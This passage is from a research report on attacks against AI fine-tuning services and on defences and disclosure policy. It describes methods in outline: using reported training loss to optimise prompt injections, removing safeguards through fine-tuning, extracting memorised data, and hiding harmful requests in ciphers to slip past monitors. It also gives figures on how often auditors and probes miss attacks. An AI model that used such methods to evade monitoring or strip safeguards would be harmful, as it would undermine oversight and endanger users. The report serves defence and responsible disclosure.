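Delaying the release of losses would slow the attacker because each round of the search depends on the last. The attack on Gemini 1.0 Pro took 90 jobs and about 15 hours per injection. If Google had held back every loss for a day, 90 jobs in sequence would have taken three months. Honest customers would also wait an extra day for each job, which would frustrate someone testing ten combinations of settings far more than someone who trains one model a year.

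These estimates follow from how the attack works, and an attacker might find ways to adapt. Microsoft's documentation still describes reporting a loss for every training step, as does Google Cloud's for at least one model.

#### The precedent of log-probabilities

Vendors have restricted a useful measurement before: the log-probabilities returned by ordinary text interfaces. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that outsiders could use them to recover part of a closed model. Other researchers used them to search for texts that manipulate a model, as Labunets's team later did with the loss.

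Some of these attacks relied on logit bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely to appear. Combined with the reported log-probabilities, it let a customer work out the probability of any token they named. Labunets and colleagues report that vendors exposed to such attacks changed their interfaces or could easily do so. Some vendors stopped returning log-probabilities, and others returned only a few. At the time of the study, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while two smaller companies, Cohere and GooseAI, still returned them for every token in the model's vocabulary.

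Developers could still check how confident the model was in the words it wrote, which is the most common use of log-probabilities, but they could no longer request the probability of a specific word. For example, a bank that uses a model to label payments may want the probability of "fraud" even when the model has chosen "normal". If "fraud" isn't among the 20 most likely tokens, the bank knows only that its probability was low. That is usually enough to make a decision, but not to rank thousands of payments by risk.

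The restriction didn't keep the information secret for long, because the fine-tuning services of the same period reported a loss calculated from the same probabilities. A vendor that restricts one measurement should check whether anything else it reports reveals the same information. If it doesn't, honest developers lose the feature while attackers move to another interface.

### Safety tests and audits before release

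A vendor can test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Microsoft runs safety evaluations at this stage, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it ran automated ones. A typical test puts a fixed list of harmful questions to the model and counts how many it answers. This can detect the removal of safeguards, but not the loss attack, which leaves the model practically unchanged. It also won't reveal whether the model recites its training data.

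Standard tests miss a lot even in the area they are meant to cover. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a model that gave harmful answers to 10% of the test questions under normal conditions and 84% under conditions like those in its training data. A tester who hasn't seen the data wouldn't know to try those conditions.

The team therefore built the auditor mentioned earlier, which judges the whole job. It is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the training file, the base model and the trained model. It looks for suspicious patterns in the file, tests them on both models, and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The vendor decides which score triggers an alarm.

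The team tested it on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, all run through OpenAI's service, and audited each one 20 times. The table shows the share of attacks it detected at three rates of false alarms:

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
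| The same, plus a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training data and both models, ten audits with a lead auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because it depends on allowing a 1% false-alarm rate, which is one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. If the vendor accepts no false alarms, the same auditor detects only 6.2% of attacks. The two versions that detected nearly half of the attacks with no false alarms look like a safer choice.

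We still don't know how often these audits would wrongly flag real customers. Zero false alarms in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, and these audits weren't independent because they repeatedly covered the same five jobs.

Some of the harmless jobs got high risk scores for understandable reasons. The auditor mistook a dataset about proteins and disease for medical misinformation. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Medical researchers and speakers of small languages could therefore face a disproportionate number of alarms. The Kashmiri example also shows that an alarm can help an honest customer, who may not know that the training has weakened the model's safeguards.

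The audits are affordable. A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the team's average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits and a lead auditor would presumably cost a little over $10. Audits that use more tools cost more. Egler and colleagues don't think the auditor is ready for commercial use because attackers would still often get past it.

#### Reading the trained model

Other methods inspect the trained model without reading the customer's data. This would help a hospital or law firm that doesn't want the vendor to look through its files.

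Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, look at how training changed a model's weights. They train some reference models to comply with harmful requests, others to refuse them, and others to do harmless tasks. They then measure whether the weight changes in an unknown model look more like those in the first group or those in the other two.

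The results are AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen harmful model higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, the average was between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the test.

In one test, the team trained pairs of models on the same harmful questions, one with answers that complied and the other with answers that refused. The method distinguished the two kinds of model with an AUROC of 0.99. An honest customer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests would therefore be unlikely to set off an alarm just because its training file is full of them.

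The method's AUROC was 0.23, worse than guessing, on models that misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. It rose to 0.72 after the team added reference models with the same kind of trigger, so a vendor would need to anticipate the attack. The results also don't show how many attacks the method would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Another method, from Parekh's *CANARY* (2026), compares the internal activity of the base model and the trained model on the same 10 to 30 prompts, and filters out differences that reflect only writing style. In his main experiment, it detected every model whose training data was at least 1% harmful, with a false-alarm rate below 2.5%. He calculated that rate from his threshold, two standard deviations above the average score of clean models, by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. He didn't count how many harmless models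 set off the alarm.

The main experiment used a very small model, with half a billion parameters. When Bao and colleagues tried the method on their larger models, its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.73. They were testing it as a competitor to their own method and may not have achieved its best performance, and they used different harmful data. Even so, a vendor shouldn't rely on the near-perfect figure until somebody reproduces it on a large model.

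#### Checking the whole account

These methods each check a single job, so they would miss an account that runs 90 jobs that train nothing, as in the attack on Gemini. A vendor could count such jobs for each account, without reading any data, and flag accounts that reach a threshold. This would barely affect honest customers, because few would reach it. An attacker could spread the jobs across more accounts, so the count would work better alongside identity checks.

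### Monitoring the finished model's use

Some attacks will get through the earlier checks. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defenses from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defense at one stage rarely stopped attacks at another. A vendor can also monitor what customers ask the finished model. OpenAI said in 2024 that it did this.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tests a probe on models whose customers hide harmful requests in a cipher. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a request. The researchers trained theirs on activity from several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and tested it on requests it hadn't seen, including some in new ciphers.

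The probe judged 96.8% to 100% of the requests correctly in each of the 14 test sets. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks only the text, caught at most 0.2% of the requests in cipher. A version of Claude told to watch for ciphers did well on most of them but caught only 45.8% of the requests in one cipher. The fine-tuned model did better when asked to judge the requests itself, but a vendor can't trust it, because the attacker chose its training data.

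The probe needed training on at least one kind of cipher to do well on others, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers who know about it and adapt. It also defends against only one family of attacks, so its results don't show how well it would detect a customer who disguises harmful questions in some other way.

Probes add little computation, but even rare errors matter when a model is heavily used. The job-search company Indeed was sending about 20 million messages a month with its fine-tuned model. A monitor that wrongly blocked 0.1% of them would block 20,000 messages to job seekers every month. The vendor also has to check every request for signs of misuse, which some customers' confidentiality rules may not allow.

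Monitoring can help against data extraction if it also checks the model's replies. Google's filter sometimes blocked Gemini 2.5 Pro from reciting a book, even after fine-tuning. Such a filter must recognise the text, so it should work better for famous novels than for a private person's address. It might also block replies to a publisher that uses the model to edit its own books.

Monitoring does nothing about the loss attack, because the attacker never needs to use the trained model.

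### Removing memorised data from the base model

Removing memorized data from the base model is the only safeguard that deals with the cause of data extraction. If the model no longer contained an address or a book chapter, fine-tuning could not recover it.

It's hard to know whether removal has succeeded. Chen's team found that a few training examples could restore personal details that GPT-2 seemed to have forgotten. A vendor that tests a repaired model only with prompts could therefore mistake hidden text for deleted text. A better test would be to fine-tune the repaired model on similar data and try the extraction again. The extraction studies described earlier measured what leaks but didn't test a way of removing it.

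Before training its next model, a vendor can also leave out personal data and delete repeated copies of the same passage, since repetition makes memorisation more likely. These steps do nothing for models already in use, and text from a popular novel will still appear in thousands of quotations and reviews.

Carelessly removing memorized text from a model could also remove knowledge that honest customers use. A tutoring app, for example, doesn't need a model that can recite *The Handmaid's Tale*, but it does need one that can discuss the plot. Customers would also have to switch to the new model and repeat their fine-tuning.

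### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Harm addressed | Evidence that it helps | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and access tiers | All three | Indirect: special access kept one attack out of ordinary customers' reach | Some lose access; others give up anonymity |
| Screening of uploaded data | Safeguard removal | Stops crude attacks, but checks on single examples have limits in principle | Less privacy, some wrongly rejected files |
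| Limits on settings | Injections aided by loss | Good reasons to expect a large effect, but no independent test | Probably small; greatest for small training files |
| Coarser or delayed loss reports | Injections aided by loss | Follows from how the attack works | Later warning of failed jobs, slower experiments |
| Standard safety tests | Safeguard removal | 19.4% of attacks detected at 1% false alarms | Short delay, some wrongly blocked models |
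| Audits of the whole job | Safeguard removal | About half of attacks detected at 0–1% false alarms, with only five harmless jobs | About $1 to $10 or more per job, less privacy, some false alarms |
| Inspection of the trained weights | Safeguard removal | Strong on open-weight models, weak on secret triggers | Little, if false alarms are rare |
| Monitoring of use | Safeguard removal, some data extraction | Over 96% accuracy on requests in cipher; no test against attackers who adapt | Less privacy, some blocked replies |
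| Removal of memorised data | Data extraction | Would remove the cause, but success is hard to verify | Possible loss of knowledge, retraining of private models |

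## Which findings vendors accept as security flaws

Outsiders found most of the attacks described so far, and a vendor that learns of one has to decide whether it is a security flaw. Vendors almost always accept reports that one customer can get into another customer's data. They are much less consistent about reports on a model's replies, and a report that the training loss helps attackers doesn't fit any of their usual categories well.

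### What the label decides

How a vendor classifies a finding determines who reads the report. Since March 2026, OpenAI has had a safety bounty separate from its security bounty. It accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found eight vendors that send AI reports to a separate form or email address and offer no reward for them. They suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers get the ordinary bug reports and data scientists get the AI ones. A data scientist may understand memorisation better but have no control over the interface that needs changing.

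The label also affects the payment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical vulnerability in a core OpenAI product, such as its API platform, can earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The safety bounty reportedly pays at most $7,500 (Briefly's news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*).

Deadlines also depend on whether the vendor classifies a finding as a vulnerability. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises to respond promptly and fix vulnerabilities in a "sensible timeframe", and asks for reasonable notice before publication in return. If a vendor decides that a finding isn't a vulnerability, it hasn't promised to fix it, and the researcher may not know what to wait for before publishing.

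Mislabeling a report does less harm when the vendor corrects the label. OpenAI may move reports between its two bounties. Google created a single panel for AI reports in October 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* says the panel pays the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security category.

### Why vendors exclude model behaviour

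A security team usually calls something a vulnerability if it lets an attacker break a rule that the system should enforce, such as a rule about who can read a file. A bad reply from a model often breaks no such rule. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a copy from March 2025, separate vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature. Google says such a feature should often stay available, with protections against large-scale misuse.

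Model behaviour is also hard to reproduce. If a prompt injection works 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close an accurate report. Piao and colleagues found that Meta gives poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI reports. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent only if it works at least half the time.

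Even a reproducible problem may have no single patch. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google says that fully preventing jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, may be infeasible. A bounty team can close a report about a missing permission check once an engineer adds the check, but no single change would let it close a report that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice.

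Duplicate reports can also be difficult to identify. Two people who report the same missing permission check have clearly found the same bug, but when two people use different prompts to get the same dangerous advice, it's hard to say whether they have found one bug or two, and so whether to pay them both. Google said in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it planned grants for research on jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates.

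The number of reports has made this worse. Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents to find bugs and write about them. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google had stopped taking product vulnerability reports in that programme after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions. These reports are a reason to be careful about widening any bounty, but most were probably about ordinary software, so they don't show that reports about model behaviour are especially bad.

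Google also argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is fair when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing at them, but it doesn't apply to a planted injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people, or to the recovery of a stranger's address.

### The case for including it

Researchers who want wider policies worry that vendors are selling products with weaknesses they admit they can't fix. Piao and colleagues call this "a worrying development" and compare it with the software industry's old habit of shipping flawed products and leaving customers with the risk. They accept that vendors can't prevent every harmful reply, but want them to monitor abuse and to stop a user, or switch off a feature, when the abuse becomes intolerable. Outside reports would help vendors do this even if engineers couldn't patch the flaw.

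They also compared vendors' policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in their study. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, misinformation 15%, and privacy breaches 11%. The incidents come from a database that relies on reports from the press and the public, so it probably misses many security problems that vendors fixed quietly. Still, a policy that covers only traditional security would leave out much of the reported harm.

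OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in a bounty on biological risks. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole range of questions. The bounty covers GPT-5.6, and researchers must apply to take part. It weakens the claim that findings about model behaviour are too vague for vendors to judge and reward. But it is limited to one kind of harm and a selected group of people, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could cope with an open programme for every kind of bad reply.

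The vendors' objections also fit some fine-tuning flaws better than others. The losses that Labunets's team used were easy to reproduce, and Google responded to their report by changing two settings. A vendor that rejected the report because no patch stops prompt injection in general would have missed an easy fix. The objections are stronger for memorised text, which a vendor can't remove with a small change, and for safeguard removal, where almost any new report partly repeats what researchers showed in 2023.

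Vendors have also been slow to say which findings they accept. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model by querying it. According to Piao and colleagues, no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did.

OpenAI's safety bounty offers a possible compromise. OpenAI may pay for findings outside its listed categories if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finding therefore doesn't have to look like a traditional vulnerability, but it must be fixable. That seems a sensible rule for paying rewards, but it's a poor way to decide which reports to read, because the flaws without a clear fix may do the most damage.

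### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues studied how vendors handle this in their written policies. They took 264 companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories of AI product. They searched bug bounty platforms, the files where websites publish security contacts, and the web for each company's reporting policy, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policies. For the companies that mentioned AI, they also traced how the policies had changed up to August 2025. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages about AI and agreed closely.

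No reporting channel was found at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that build large general-purpose models did better, with 8% lacking a channel and 48% mentioning AI.

Data-science and machine-learning platforms, which sell software for building and running models, were the worst group, with 68% having no channel. The team points out that attackers often can't reach these products as easily as a public chatbot. The figure also has little bearing on the fine-tuning services in this report, because the team counted a company with its own large models as a model provider even if it sold other products.

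When a policy did mention a particular kind of AI finding, the team recorded whether the vendor accepted it:

| Kind of finding | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
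| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |

The percentages come from very small numbers. The 90% for model extraction is nine out of 10 mentions, so if one vendor changed its policy, the figure would move by 10 points. The figures for prompt injection and jailbreaking come from 14 and 11 mentions. Only about 3% of the 264 vendors are known to accept reports of model extraction, and most of the others don't mention it, so the 90% doesn't apply to AI vendors as a whole.

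In the study, "model extraction" means copying what a model can do by querying it, and doesn't include recovering the text it was trained on. A report about memorised email addresses could fall under inference attacks, data leakage or information disclosure, categories with lower shares and even smaller numbers.

Piao and colleagues think vendors accept model extraction as a security flaw so readily because it threatens their own intellectual property. That may be part of the reason, but vendors just as readily accept unauthorised access to data, which often hurts customers. Vendors may also accept both because their security teams already know how to deal with theft and broken permissions.

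The team noticed that policies tend to accept findings they describe as broken security rules and exclude those they describe with terms such as "jailbreak". This suggests that researchers should choose their words carefully. Vendors are probably more likely to accept "the service reveals other people's email addresses" than "fine-tuning jailbreaks the model", even if the evidence is the same.

A policy doesn't always predict what the vendor will do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection, even though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities. The study didn't follow individual reports, so it doesn't show how often vendors go beyond or fall short of their policies.

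Policies that mention AI tend to be fuller in other ways. They are more likely to include a safe harbour, and 65% give a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of those that don't mention AI. The team found 33 bounties with public information on rewards for AI findings. Twenty of them paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

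### Three findings under five vendors' rules

Vendors treat some fine-tuning findings very differently from others. A researcher might show that the reported loss helps attackers write injections, that a fine-tuned model recites personal data the base model had memorised, or that one customer can copy another's private model. The table gives the likely response to each as of December 2026. "Stated" means the vendor's published wording covers the finding, and every other entry is an inference from that wording.

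| Vendor and date of wording | Loss that helps write injections | Memorised personal data | Another customer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March and November 2026 | Possibly, case by case | Probably no reward | Accepted (stated) |
| Google, March and October 2025 | Possibly, as an abuse risk | Possibly, if sensitive | Accepted (stated) |
| Microsoft, up to August 2025 | Unclear | Possibly | Probably accepted |
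| Amazon, up to August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably accepted |
| Anthropic, up to August 2025 | Possibly, as a safety concern | Possibly, as a safety concern | Probably accepted |

The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic rely on what Piao and colleagues reported about their policies, which may have changed since.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's safety bounty covers injections that make a user's agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. A researcher could use the training loss to write such an injection and then report it, but OpenAI might fix only the agent, not the fine-tuning service. OpenAI would judge a report about the loss itself under its case-by-case rule. That report should have a fair chance of being accepted, because raising the minimum learning rate would be a discrete fix.

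Memorised personal data fits the bounty's rules less well. The bounty covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, which doesn't include a stranger's email address. The case-by-case rule requires a problem to have a discrete fix, and memorisation has none. OpenAI may still act on a report that it doesn't pay for. Before the safety bounty existed, OpenAI acknowledged the findings of Chen's team and blocked the prompt that Nasr's team had used to extract text.

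Access to another customer's model clearly falls under OpenAI's security bounty, which covers anything that gives users data or functions beyond their permissions. The reward depends on severity, and rates have risen sharply. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* says researchers at Parameter Labs had received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. It cites access to users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw, which can earn up to $100,000 before bonuses. Copying a private model might be comparably severe if the model had memorised the customer's letters or medical records.

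The advertised maximum reward of about $172,000 includes a 30% bonus for flaws in recent features. A fine-tuning flaw is unlikely to qualify for that bonus because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Without the bonus, the maximum is about $132,000. A researcher can still earn 15% extra for a reproducible demonstration, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

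OpenAI's announcement of the safety bounty doesn't promise a response within any particular time.

#### Google

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* (October 2025), Google's AI bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems, although Google still encourages people to report them. A researcher who describes the loss attack as a new kind of prompt injection may therefore not be paid. Describing the reported loss as an abuse risk would be more accurate and probably more profitable. Google defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way, and its 2025 rules offered between $100 and $13,337 for such findings. Google acted on the original report from Labunets's team before it set up the current programme.

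In Google's AI reward program, the closest category for memorised personal data seems to be the exfiltration of sensitive data. McDade (2025) reports in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* that the reward for this is up to $15,000, compared with $5,000 for stealing a model. But Google may intend the category only for data taken from a user's account, such as private emails.

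Fine-tuning now runs on Google Cloud, which has its own bounty. The March 2025 copy of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covers, in principle, any Cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data. The rules explicitly list breaches between customers. Depending on the product, Google pays $3,133.70 to $25,000 if the attacker can only read the data, and $5,000 to $50,000 if the attacker can also change it.

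The rates are lower when the attacker already has a role in the victim's organisation or project. They reach $20,000 for changing data without permission and $13,337 for reading a whole project's data. The flaw Unit 42 found in custom training jobs would probably fall into this group, because the attacker would be an employee.

The Cloud rules also tell researchers to target only their own accounts and never to try to access anyone else's data. Researchers can still test for a breach between customers by opening two accounts and attacking one from the other. The rules work badly for memorisation, though, because nobody can prove that a model memorised a stranger's address without retrieving it.

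Google doesn't set a deadline for its response in these rules. It judges reports on the impact they demonstrate and expects a realistic attack scenario. It pays half the normal amount for a poor report and one and a half times as much as normal for an exceptional one, which must explain the root cause and propose a patch or another effective mitigation.

Google has spent only a small part of its bounty money on AI flaws. SecurityWeek reported that researchers had earned just over $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products by October 2025, while Google (2023) reported paying more than $12 million for vulnerabilities of all kinds in a single year. The difference may reflect narrow scope, low rewards or a small number of serious AI flaws.

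#### Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic

Microsoft publishes a separate severity scale for AI vulnerabilities and changed its AI rules more often than any other company Piao and colleagues studied. Its attention to stolen models suggests it takes leaks from models seriously, so a report of memorised personal data might qualify as a security flaw. The passages the team quotes from Microsoft don't show how it would treat the reported loss.

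Amazon excludes some bad replies because, it says, they concern responsible use of AI and have "no clear application security impact". It could apply the same exclusion to a model that recites an address, or treat the address as leaked data. The loss attack is also hard to classify, because the person it harms may be using a different company's application.

Anthropic has the most welcoming language of the three. It says it actively seeks reports of any safety concern about Claude, which is broad enough to include memorised data and perhaps a loss value that reveals information. However, it doesn't guarantee a reward for these reports.

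All three would probably accept a report of access to another customer's model, since every policy in the study that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it.

Which company to tell depends on who can fix the flaw. Amazon runs fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, so it would have to change the loss values it reports or fix a breach between customers, while only Anthropic could retrain the base model. Microsoft and OpenAI divide the work the same way for GPT-4.1. A researcher who extracts memorised addresses through Microsoft's service may therefore need to report to both companies, and one may accept the finding while the other rejects it.

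## When researchers should publish, and how much

After reporting a flaw, a researcher has to decide when to publish and how much detail to give. Coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in security research, fits fine-tuning flaws poorly, mainly because vendors often can't fix them completely.

### The 90-day norm

Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, sends the vendor a detailed private report and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes when the 90 days are up, unless the vendor gets a short extension by committing to release a fix within the next 14 days.

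The private report gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before attackers can read about it, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to act in that time. For more than a decade, the team's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team was also seeing more evidence that attackers found the same vulnerabilities independently, so users were at risk for as long as the vendor delayed.

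The 30 days after a fix give users time to install it. Publishing the details after that helps defenders test the fix and look for similar problems. Project Zero argues that secrecy at this stage mostly hurts defenders, because attackers study the patch to find the flaw, and few defenders have time to do the same.

Of the 2,131 vulnerabilities in Project Zero's count as of July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5% before the deadline or its extension ran out. The team published the other 95 without a fix. It's hard to say how much the deadline contributed, since large software companies may have become faster at fixing vulnerabilities for other reasons.

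The deadline doesn't have to be 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Project Zero rarely makes exceptions. It extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, once to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

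Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been trialling early announcements. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed reports sent to Apple on 30 October with deadlines on 28 January 2027.

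### Why fine-tuning flaws are harder to handle

#### There may be no complete fix

A deadline puts pressure on a vendor that is slow to fix a fixable flaw, but it can't make a vendor remove memorised text from a model if nobody knows how to do that cheaply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix only part of the problem, and are expensive or make the model perform worse. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* says that in conversations with AI developers it isn't always clear "what 'fixing' a vulnerability might mean".

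When a vendor says it can't or won't fix a flaw, Project Zero's policy is to publish the technical details and treat the flaw as an ordinary bug, which anyone may discuss. This encourages vendors to take reports seriously, because they can't dismiss a report and still expect secrecy. But applied to memorisation, the policy would oddly give 90 days to a vendor that promised to look into the matter and none to one that honestly admitted it had no fix.

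#### Outsiders can't inspect the fix

Researchers can take apart a patched program that runs on their own computers, but a fine-tuning service runs on the vendor's machines, so they can only send it jobs and look at the results. They can easily check whether the service now rejects a very low learning rate. To learn whether the losses it still reports help an attacker, they would have to repeat much of the attack, which may be why nobody seems to have published such a test of Google's fix.

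Hosting also lets the vendor change the service for everyone at once, so customers don't need 30 days to install a fix. Attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer, although they may notice a new limit in the documentation and guess the reason for it. Project Zero's argument for publishing details soon after a fix is therefore weaker for a fine-tuning service than for a web browser.

#### Several vendors may share the flaw

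Several vendors reported a training loss and let customers choose a low learning rate, so a paper about an attack on one service could also help attackers target the others. If a researcher tells only one vendor, the rest learn of the flaw when the paper is published, at the same time as attackers. Telling all of them avoids this, but more people then know about the flaw before it is public, and the slowest vendor may delay publication.

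Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication. In its experience, sharing increased the risk of leaks, slowed patches, and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC, by contrast, generally tells anyone it trusts who could help with the solution, often including vendors whose products aren't vulnerable. CERT/CC's approach is better suited to a flaw in a design that several vendors share, since Project Zero's works best when one company is responsible for the fix.

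#### Some damage is permanent

A fix can't retrieve data that an attacker has already extracted, and it may not stop prompt injections that have already been written. Google's new settings made it harder to develop injections using the loss, but existing ones would still work for as long as the target model remained vulnerable to them. A long private period is therefore harmful if attackers already know about the flaw, but publishing would alert them if they don't, and the researcher usually can't tell whether they know.

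### What researchers have done so far

The table compares fine-tuning flaws with related cases.

| Case | Vendor told | Public | Fixed | Published or held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack on Gemini (Labunets and colleagues) | 18 November 2024 | January 2025 | Early April 2025, not tested independently | Method and code published |
| Memorised text from ChatGPT (Nasr and colleagues) | Before publication | November 2023 | OpenAI blocked the known prompt | Method published |
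| Removal of GPT-4's safeguards (Pelrine and colleagues) | No date in the team's summary | 20 December 2023 | No complete fix | Methods published |
| Upload flaw in Vertex AI (Unit 42) | Before publication | 2026 | About six weeks after the report | Explanation published |

Google took about 19 weeks to change two fine-tuning settings after Labunets's team reported the problem, compared with six weeks to repair the upload flaw. The settings may have taken longer because changing them required a harder decision about honest customers' training jobs, or because Google gave the report a lower priority.

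Labunets's team published about two months after its report, which was later than CERT/CC's 45-day deadline (2 January 2025) but earlier than a 90-day deadline (16 February). Waiting the full 90 days wouldn't have been enough, because Google needed about six more weeks after that. For more than two months after publication, anyone who read the paper could try the attack on a working service.

It's unclear whether this hurt anyone or made Google act faster. There seem to be no public reports of attackers using the method during those months, and Google may have planned the same fix before the paper appeared. The team also released its code, but the version of the paper that links to it already describes Google's fix, so the code may not have been available while the flaw was open.

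The team's disclosure statement names only Google, which is understandable because the team had success rates only for Gemini. But privately warning the other vendors whose settings the team compared would have taken little effort, even without proof.

In their 2023 paper, Nasr and colleagues thank OpenAI for working with them on a mitigation, so OpenAI evidently had a chance to act before publication. That mitigation didn't stop the later fine-tuning attack, so a vendor can meet the disclosure deadline for one attack without fixing the underlying problem.

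The abstract of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes an attack but leaves out one of the results. The team used an ordinary text interface to recover one layer of the weights of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The abstract gives the hidden dimensions of those models, a basic measure of their size, as 1,024 and 2,048. The team also recovered the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the abstract omits that number and says that extracting the whole layer would cost under $2,000. Readers can judge how serious the attack is without knowing that number.

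#### A case with seven vendors

CERT/CC has handled at least one AI flaw that affected most of the industry. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two ways of getting chatbots to ignore their safeguards. Both worked with almost the same wording on services from many companies. CERT/CC described the methods in general terms and didn't print the prompts.

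The coordinator notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X on 8 April. The publication date was 25 April for all seven, so the first five companies got 50 days, Meta got 38, and X got 17. The late notices may have had a good reason, such as new evidence that those companies' models were vulnerable, but they show why a coordinator should look for other affected vendors at the start.

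The notice includes a statement from only one vendor, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC published this view, as it promises in its policy to do when a vendor disagrees. It also reported that various vendors had changed their services, but didn't name them or give dates, so a customer couldn't tell whether a particular chatbot was now safe.

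An earlier case with one vendor was simpler. On 16 December 2024, CERT/CC told OpenAI about a way around ChatGPT's safeguards. Its entry for OpenAI, in a notice by Cullen, is dated 30 January 2025, 45 days later. OpenAI had mitigated the flaw by then.

### The dispute over publication

People disagree about when to publish and how much. CERT/CC and Project Zero both set firm deadlines, but CERT/CC advises researchers to limit the detail, while Project Zero publishes a lot of it. Others would wait for a defense before publishing anything.

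#### Publish when the deadline passes

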